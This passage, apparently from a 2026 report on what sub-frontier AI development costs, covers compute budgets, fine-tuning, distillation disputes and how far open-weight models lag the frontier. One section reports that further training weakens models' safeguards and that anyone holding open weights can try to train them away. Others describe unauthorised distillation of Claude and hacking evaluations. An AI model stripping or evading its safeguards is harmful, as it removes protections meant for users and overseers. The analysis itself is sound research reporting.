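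At a frontier company the share is smaller. The best available breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, about $2 billion of it on running models for users and $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, other research and unreleased models. These figures exclude staff, but an earlier study by Epoch AI researchers estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost of four large models, including GPT-4.

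### Why development costs more than the final run

Training runs often go wrong. *K2-Horizon* documents 40 times the K2 Team had to return its largest model to an earlier saved version, usually because the loss had suddenly jumped. Near step 199,555, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, but the loss jumped again on five of the six attempts that got far enough. Going back to step 196,000 solved that problem, but the run soon got stuck again and restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before engineers went further back.

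The deepest of these rollbacks erased 4,217 steps. At 34 million tokens a step, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as all of Talkie's training. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase of the run, rollbacks would have added 36% to pre-training compute. The real figure is probably much lower, though it would also include many short restarts.

A smooth final run can also follow failed ones. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three of its models finished training without a single spike in the loss, but the first attempts at Trinity Large were unstable. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which parts process each token, and it has to share the work fairly evenly among them. The usual method adjusts the router by a fixed amount at each step, so it can keep overshooting the right setting. Arcee's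 engineers switched to adjustments that shrink as the balance improves. The price of the successful run doesn't include the work of finding this fix.

Arcee also trained two smaller models on 10 trillion tokens each, partly to test its methods before the large run. Together they took about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18% of what Trinity Large took. Both were also useful products, so not all of this compute was overhead.

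Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly with 4-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. To check whether the lower precision harmed the model, it took copies at three points in training and continued each for 74 billion tokens using 16-bit numbers. The loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. These three checks used about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than the entire pre-training run of INTELLECT-1 but only about 1% of Nemotron's.

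*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of text for training, shows how much research compute normally goes unreported. The experiments in the paper took about 34,000 chip-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs raised the project's total by 50%, to about 51,000. One run of the largest model in the study took 1,700. The ratio of research compute to a single training run would be different for a commercial developer, because an academic study exists to run experiments, but the developer still has to choose a mixture somehow.

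Preparing data takes compute too. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pre-training text were synthetic. If a model with 32 billion active parameters had written all of it, at two operations per active parameter for each token, the work would have taken:

2 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^13 ≈ 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 30% of the compute used to pre-train the team's largest model, though the team could spread the cost over several models.

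Post-training has grown as developers have turned from chatbots to agents. DeepSeek counted only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, or 0.2% of the total. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist teachers and then combined their abilities in one model. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens in its final stage of supervised training alone, more than Talkie's entire training text. Cost estimates that cover only pre-training therefore leave out more today than they did in 2024.

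### What stays scarce when compute gets cheaper?

Since 2025, know-how and general text have become easier to get, but renting chips has become more expensive and agents have created new demands on developers.

Experienced staff still matter, but a developer can now get much of their knowledge from other companies and published work. Arcee's team had never pre-trained a model at this scale. It relied on Prime Intellect for computing and Datology for data, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview*. Thinking Machines largely followed DeepSeek-V3 when it designed Inkling's mixture-of-experts layers, and the K2 Team took the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Newcomers can also learn from the failures recorded in the K2 Team's published training logs.

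Teams that follow published recipes still need judgement. The K2 Team first planned to process about as much text in each training step as DeepSeek had for V3. In tests on small models, halving the amount reduced the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1%, but the improvement on text outside the training set was at most 1.1%, and one of the three models got slightly worse. The team halved the amount anyway, though tests on such small models can't establish that this was right for a 375-billion-parameter model.

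AI may reduce the shortage of specialist engineers. Moonshot reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. Optimising kernels can save a great deal of money. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained models up to 1.71 times as fast by writing custom kernels and changing how the chips shared the optimiser's work. Anyone can download a capable coding model, so a company doesn't need to train its own to get this help.

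Getting enough general English text is no longer a serious obstacle. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens to choose from, twice what it could use. Much of its English text came from a collection that Nvidia publishes. In the main stage of training, it used only about 40% of the English web text available, compared with 82% of the Korean web text it had gathered itself. A developer that wants a model for a smaller language may therefore run short of data before it runs short of compute.

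A better tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can make a compute budget cover more text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with an emphasis on Korean whose tokenizer can treat several words as one token. The model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The other tokenizers its developers compared would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion, so theirs cut the count by at least a sixth. Arcee tried a similar method that cut the number of English tokens by about 29%, but it found no improvement in the model's performance and went back to an ordinary tokenizer.

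Environments for training agents are harder to get than text. An environment needs a task, somewhere to attempt it and a reliable way to check the result. The K2 Team used sandboxes, a search engine and simulated users. It had to train the merged model further because the model performed poorly with unfamiliar software for running agents. Nvidia and the K2 Team have released environments or the programs for building them, which gives newcomers more to start from than they had in 2025. But customers now expect models to complete long tasks, so newcomers also have to build more.

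Scores published by Thinking Machines suggest how much post-training matters. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.5 were trained with similar amounts of compute and scored within about a point of each other on difficult science questions. But Kimi scored 64.0% to Nemotron's 44.7% on one test of using software tools, while Nemotron led 56.4% to 51.3% on a test of work in a computer terminal. Pre-training compute doesn't explain differences in both directions, so post-training is the likelier cause.

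Renting chips has become harder because H100 prices rose during 2026. Some public projects avoid the market by using national supercomputers, as the Swiss universities did. Others could use chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Vooturi and colleagues trained models on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips, and kept about 90% of the expected speed when they scaled from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles. However, they fully trained only two small models. They stopped training a 220-billion-parameter model after 100 billion tokens, so they showed that the system works at scale but didn't produce a sub-frontier model.

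The Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the largest AI companies. Its October 2026 report found working alternatives in every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. That fits the evidence here if a working alternative doesn't have to be equally good.

Serving users can cost more than training the model. The published weights of the K2 Team's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, so just holding them in memory takes at least six H200 chips. Kimi K3 would need 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, more than a server with eight H200s can hold. SK Telecom designed A.X K2 with serving costs in mind, accepting less efficient training to make the model faster to run.

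Sub-frontier developers usually have to recover these costs while charging less than frontier developers. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro when OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. A developer can avoid the cost of serving by publishing the weights and letting other companies run the model, but then those companies earn most of the revenue.

### How many organisations can train at each level?

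There is no complete count of the developers that have trained capable models from scratch. The best starting point is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It contains 33 models from 12 developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Thinking Machines, which trained the model Inkling, is the thirteenth.

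Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's highest confidence rating. Epoch AI based some of the others on benchmark scores, estimating how much compute a model would normally need to achieve them. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model had used 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI also found 22 models that probably used less than 10^25 FLOP but might have used more.

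Another eight developers have trained models using between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, the K2 Team, SK Telecom, Arcee, Ai2 and the Swiss universities.

| Training compute | Developers at or above this level | How firm is the count? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | xAI and Anthropic, almost certainly OpenAI and Google | Weak: only xAI's figure rests on good evidence |
| 10^25 FLOP | At least 13 | Moderate: a few models are close to the line, and the main list is old |
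| 10^24 FLOP | At least 21 | Good as a minimum, but several known developers publish too little to count |
| 10^23 FLOP | Unknown, but more than 21 | Weak: no recent count of developers |
| 10^22 FLOP | Unknown | Within reach of small teams and some individuals |

The number of models at lower compute levels grew quickly even before the recent fall in costs. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, only two models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, while developers released over 40 at that scale in 2023 alone.

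An organisation that has trained a large model may not be able to do it again. Inflection is on the list because of models from 2023 and 2024, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. Other developers could use more compute than they do. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, nearly three times what it used for its latest model, the much better Nemotron 3 Ultra. The newer model falls below 10^25 FLOP because its design is more efficient, not because Nvidia ran out of chips.

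More developers will probably pass that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's list has just under three models per developer, and at that ratio the forecast models would come from roughly 37 to 111 developers. This range could be too high if the largest companies release most of the new models, or if more developers follow Nvidia in getting better results from less compute.

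## How much can be built on models that others have trained?

A developer that downloads an open-weight model can skip most of pre-training. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and news, made Thomson-1.0-Large by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models for three more weeks. On legal tests, the new model scored five points above the Qwen model and matched Claude Opus 4.8. According to Chen, Parker and colleagues' *Thomson*, the final run cost under $450,000 in computing, but the whole effort cost about $40 million.

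### Training a downloaded model further

Fine-tuning usually means training a model on examples of good answers. A cheap and common version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a matrix of parameters W, LoRA uses:

W + BA

Only B and A change during training. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Customers can also share one copy of the original model, each with their own B and A. This sharing let Prime Intellect offer a training service that charges by the token instead of by the hour.

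Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that when Thomson Reuters tried LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, the model improved at the target tasks but got worse at others. C3 AI, a business software company, needed a model that understood its proprietary programming system, which public text doesn't cover. A system that looked up relevant documents for each question passed only 11% of C3 AI's coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60%, but took around two minutes to respond.

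Continued pre-training can teach a model this kind of knowledge. The developer resumes next-token prediction on specialist text, usually mixed with general text so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion tokens, and its Qwen model activates 17 billion parameters for each one:

6 × 17 × 10^9 × 200 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about as much compute as Talkie's entire training used. Few companies have the text for this, though. Thomson Reuters had several trillion tokens of its own to choose from.

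Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, tested whether continued pre-training still helps after reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor Research Team, 2026). The team gave a small Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

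In the version of reinforcement learning that Cursor used, the model attempts each task several times, and attempt i earns a reward r_i. The training program then calculates an advantage:

A_i = r_i − average reward for that task

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Many developers also divide A_i by the standard deviation of the rewards. Cursor doesn't, because when all the attempts are equally correct, the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences between them. The expensive part is giving every attempt a working computer with the right code and tools. Cursor built a system that can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster.

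Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. In that case, training would raise the success rate of a single attempt, but not the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In Cursor's training run, both went up. The starting model's ability therefore doesn't seem to be a firm limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, at least for programming.

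### Learning from a teacher's outputs

In the simplest form of distillation, the student model imitates text that the teacher has written. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training minimises:

L_text = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here q is the probability the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is ordinary next-token training on text generated by another model.

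The student can instead match the probability p that the teacher gives to every token v in the vocabulary:

L_prob = Σ_t Σ_v p(v | x, y_<t) log [p(v | x, y_<t) ÷ q(v | x, y_<t)]

This sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. Its text will contain only one of these words, but its probabilities give the student all three figures. Over a very large amount of text, the words would appear in those proportions, so both methods train the student towards the same probabilities, though imitating text takes many more examples.

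Any paid interface that returns text makes the first method technically possible, though the seller's terms may forbid it. Some interfaces also return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which allows a partial version of the second. Matching the full set of probabilities generally requires the teacher's weights. Cursor had Kimi K2.5's weights, so it could use the second method to train extra layers that speed up its model by predicting several tokens at once.

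Training a model to imitate another's text can cost very little when the task is narrow. *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) describes copying a 9-billion-parameter model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The larger model answered 8,797 example requests, and a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned from the answers. The computing cost $16. The smaller model's output was valid 99.7% of the time, although valid output isn't necessarily as good as the larger model's.

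### What have companies gained?

The table compares three models with their starting points.

| Model | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's own coding test | 36.0 | 61.3 | About three times the starting model's compute |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Qwen3.5-397B | Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | Under $450,000 for the final run, $40 million in all |
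| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | The same model before this training | Office automation tasks | 34.0 | 57.7 | About 11 hours on 128 chips |

Composer 2 scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and above Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's test. Cursor made the test from its own engineers' work and trained the model with the same tools, so a large gain on it is unsurprising. The model's score also rose from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, it scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on that test when Cursor ran it but 73.0 in Moonshot's own results, so there may have been almost no improvement there. Independent results for the next version, Composer 2.5, are more convincing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents.

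Cursor still spent heavily to build Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, so Cursor would have added about 1.7 × 10^25, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. At the price and speed of the chips in the Covenant-72B run, that much compute would cost about $60 million. The true cost may be quite different, because Cursor used newer chips and lower-precision numbers, and Robinson may have counted compute differently from Epoch AI.

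Over half of Thomson's average gain of 5.5 points comes from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality (51.5 to 97.3) and long documents (53.0 to 75.3). The average gain on the other 22 is under 3 points. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and its scores in factuality, mathematics and robustness also fell. But it gained 15 points on a test of legal agents, which is closer to what Thomson Reuters needs. Expert judges preferred its answers to those of Claude Opus 4.8 in 58% of comparisons and preferred Opus in 30%.

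The final run accounted for about 1% of the $40 million. Arcee trained four models from scratch for $20 million, so starting from open weights doesn't guarantee a cheap project. Thomson Reuters paid about 30 scientists and engineers, and could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Lorica reports that the model handles only 5 to 10% of the work in the company's legal assistant, mostly reading large collections of documents, while commercial models and smaller ones do the rest.

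Smaller companies can buy many of the tools they need. By November 2026 Prime Intellect was selling Model Factory, a service that collects records of a model's failures, turns them into training tasks and trains the model on them. The company's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that Ramp, a finance company, used Prime Intellect's tools to train a 35-billion-parameter model that finds information in spreadsheets 4% more accurately and 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6. The Nemotron result in the table also comes from Prime Intellect. That run took about 1,400 chip-hours, or roughly $9,000 at the price Cruz gives for Nvidia's B200, but someone first had to build and check 2,500 tasks. Both results come from the company selling the service, and both cover narrow kinds of work. Still, Prime Intellect says its annualised revenue passed $100 million in under a year, so customers evidently find the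 service useful.

### The dispute over distillation

The leading American companies object when rivals train on their outputs without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

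Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a later letter to American lawmakers, attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That figure may include some or all of the 28.8 million.

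OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used large-scale distillation, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether the company had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI made the accusation itself on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By then, several American agencies had issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies.

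China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's claims groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry had answered earlier accusations about Kimi K3 in the same way. It denied any distillation of American models but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

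Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate, and says frontier companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to competitors distilling its models against its terms. Fortune (2026) mentioned alongside this complaint that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training data. American developers also train on text from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did when it used Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling. Florian Brand, an engineer at Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that the concerns are largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of training (*Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*). His employer sells training on open-weight models, so he isn't a neutral observer either.

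The alleged volumes suggest that Brand is right about the share of training, but that this share could still matter. Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so the table assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange. Exchanges in long programming sessions could contain many more.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Text at 2,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February) | 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens |
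| Moonshot (February) | 3.4 million | 7 billion tokens |
| MiniMax (February) | 13 million | 26 billion tokens |
| Alibaba (September) | 151 million | 302 billion tokens |

DeepSeek's total would be about a hundred-thousandth of the text it used to pre-train V4-Pro. Alibaba's would be close to the 330 billion tokens in the K2 Team's last stage of supervised training, which is enough to shape a model's behaviour. However, Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. Grades can be used as rewards in reinforcement learning, and a small number of good ones may be more useful than a lot of text.

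Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to defend the chip export controls it has long supported. The claim may be true, but nobody has published a measurement of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. To measure that contribution, someone would have to train the same model with and without the disputed text.

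### Does a student learn more than its lessons?

Training a weak model on a stronger model's answers can make it look much more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were competitive with ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The small models had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. They had at most 13 billion parameters and very little imitation data by today's standards, so a large, well-trained model could plausibly learn more from imitation.

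Evidence about current models is indirect. Kimi K3 scored close to frontier models on popular benchmarks but well behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber ability. The Decoder suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. They could equally come from tuning the model to well-known benchmarks, or from less reinforcement learning in those subjects.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten models doesn't fully fit the distillation explanation. Anthropic says Moonshot targeted Claude's coding and agent skills. In the comparison, Kimi K3 came first in coding, nine points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but last in general agent tasks. If Moonshot copied both skills from Claude, only one transferred well. A student model also rarely beats its teacher by imitation alone, so Moonshot probably did a good deal of its own work on coding.

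### Do safeguards survive further training?

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

Thomson Reuters had a similar experience with a much larger model. The original Qwen model scored 95.9 on adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted answers. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London also trained a version, Snowdon, to change its values. Snowdon became far more politically neutral, but its score fell to 78.8. Thomson-1.0-Large scored 93.4, so a developer that takes care can keep most of a model's safeguards. On a separate robustness test, Thomson-1.0-Large was still about 6 points below the original.

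Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This makes sense, since a developer collecting examples of good programming has no reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic gives no measurements, and the developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards. In Chen and colleagues' adversarial tests, models from three of the developers that Anthropic has accused scored between 81 (DeepSeek's V4-Pro) and 94 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2). These models have some safeguards, though anyone who downloads the weights can try to train them away.

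### What if the main providers stopped?

Composer and Thomson would keep working if Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, because nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded, but their makers would stop getting better models to start from. C3 AI has already repeated its training over five generations as stronger open models appeared. Chen and colleagues estimate that their methods made up for as much as seven months of progress at the leading companies. If the frontier kept the same pace and Thomson Reuters found no further improvements, that advantage would be gone within seven months.

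Some companies could pre-train a replacement. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on its base, so it could afford the computing. It would also need the data and expertise. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who leads AI research at Thomson Reuters, says a billion dollars "might just produce something that is competitive" from scratch (Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*). Arcee's budget shows that a capable model can cost far less, but Schwarz is right that most companies would find even that hard to justify.

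A more likely response would be to switch suppliers. Nvidia, Arcee and the K2 Team publish weights, and others could use the K2 Team's data and code to continue its work. Switching would have drawbacks, though, because open-weight models have different strengths.

Companies that rely on someone else's service are more exposed. Reddit customises Amazon's models through a managed service, and Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through an American company, Fireworks AI. Moonshot called Cursor's arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor could in principle run the model elsewhere because its weights are published, but a company that customises a closed model may have no weights to move to another provider.

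Developers that distil closed models would lose access to them as soon as the frontier companies managed to shut them out. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, Composer 2 and Inkling may both have learned from Claude indirectly, and their makers would also have weaker models to start from. All these developers could still use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which doesn't require a stronger model to learn from.

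## How far behind the frontier are these models, and will the gap close?

In measurements made in 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to eight months. Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trail by up to a year. The lag for open-weight models has no clear trend, and whether the gap eventually closes depends on how one measures ability.

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI and two government bodies. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the spring and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

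| Measured by | Date | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | General | A year or less |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
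| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### How researchers measure the lag

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

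This test is generous, since an open-weight model can score lower in 94% of the samples and still count as level. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, which also suggests that four months is too low.

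CAISI uses a method from exam scoring, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. V4-Pro's ability was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

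AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence, because it has few of them and a model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan.

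The figure for consumer graphics cards is over a year old, but a newer model supports it. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. In February 2026 it reached a score on Epoch AI's index that a closed model had first passed ten months earlier. Compressing the model to 4 bits would probably reduce its ability slightly, so a lag of about a year still seems reasonable.

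### Why these figures can mislead

DeepSeek's own results showed V4-Pro matching closed models that were about two months old, while CAISI's showed it eight months behind. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results and included tests that aren't public. CAISI also ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference.

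Tuning to public benchmarks is one possible explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% and 41% on these tests, nearly matching V4-Pro. PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones better, whoever made them.

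Easy tests can hide a gap too, because models of different ability can all score near 100%. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two later models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

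The choice of task can change which model is ahead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it was far behind at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

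Public comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appears to be six months behind is nine months behind the company's best work. The rival may also have an unreleased model, but Epoch AI expects that, on balance, its figures understate the gap.

Some testing choices make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI didn't try to maximize their performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI tested closed models with some safeguards turned off, so its scores reflect what those models can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get.

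### Has the lag been shrinking?

The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. For hacking, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months that October. Another Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

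The followers appear to be further behind in the latest scores. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, reports that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one on Artificial Analysis' index by 4 points in January 2026 and by 18 in early December. Much of that increase came from the index's switch to harder and more private tests in October. But on the new version alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by 7 and the top Chinese score by 1. One strong release can move the gap that far in either direction.

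A roughly steady lag means followers have been improving about as fast as leaders, but they have done so while increasing their spending. Developers such as Moonshot have trained larger models over time, and many have also trained them on stronger models' outputs. If a follower's spending stayed the same while the leader's grew, the lag would increase by almost six months a year at the rates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. The paper argues that such a follower would still come close to the leader in ability.

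### The argument that the gap will close

Gundlach and colleagues start from a common rule for how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as effective compute C increases:

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part, A·C^(−α), shrinks more and more slowly as compute grows. With the paper's value of α = 0.155, halving the avoidable part takes about 90 times as much compute.

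Suppose a leader and a follower begin with the same compute, C₀. The follower spends the same amount every year, and better chips and algorithms multiply its effective compute by a = 3.92 annually. The leader also increases its spending, so its effective compute grows by a factor of b = 14. After t years, the difference in loss is:

ΔL = A·C₀^(−α) × (a^(−αt) − b^(−αt))

The difference starts at zero and grows at first, because the leader's loss falls faster. Eventually the leader has little avoidable error left to remove, while the follower is still removing plenty. The difference peaks when both losses are falling at the same rate:

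ln(a) × a^(−αt) = ln(b) × b^(−αt)

Solving for t gives:

t = ln(ln b ÷ ln a) ÷ (α × ln(b ÷ a))

t = ln(2.639 ÷ 1.366) ÷ (0.155 × 1.273) ≈ 3.3 years

An older study of how loss falls with compute gave α = 0.057. With that value, the peak comes after about 9 years, which the paper rounds to about 10. A smaller α delays the peak but doesn't raise it relative to the starting point. With either value, the largest difference is 24% of the avoidable loss both developers began with.

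The next table shows the paper's example, in which both developers start with $1,000 and about 10^20 FLOP, using α = 0.155.

| Years | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference | Leader's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | $3,600 |
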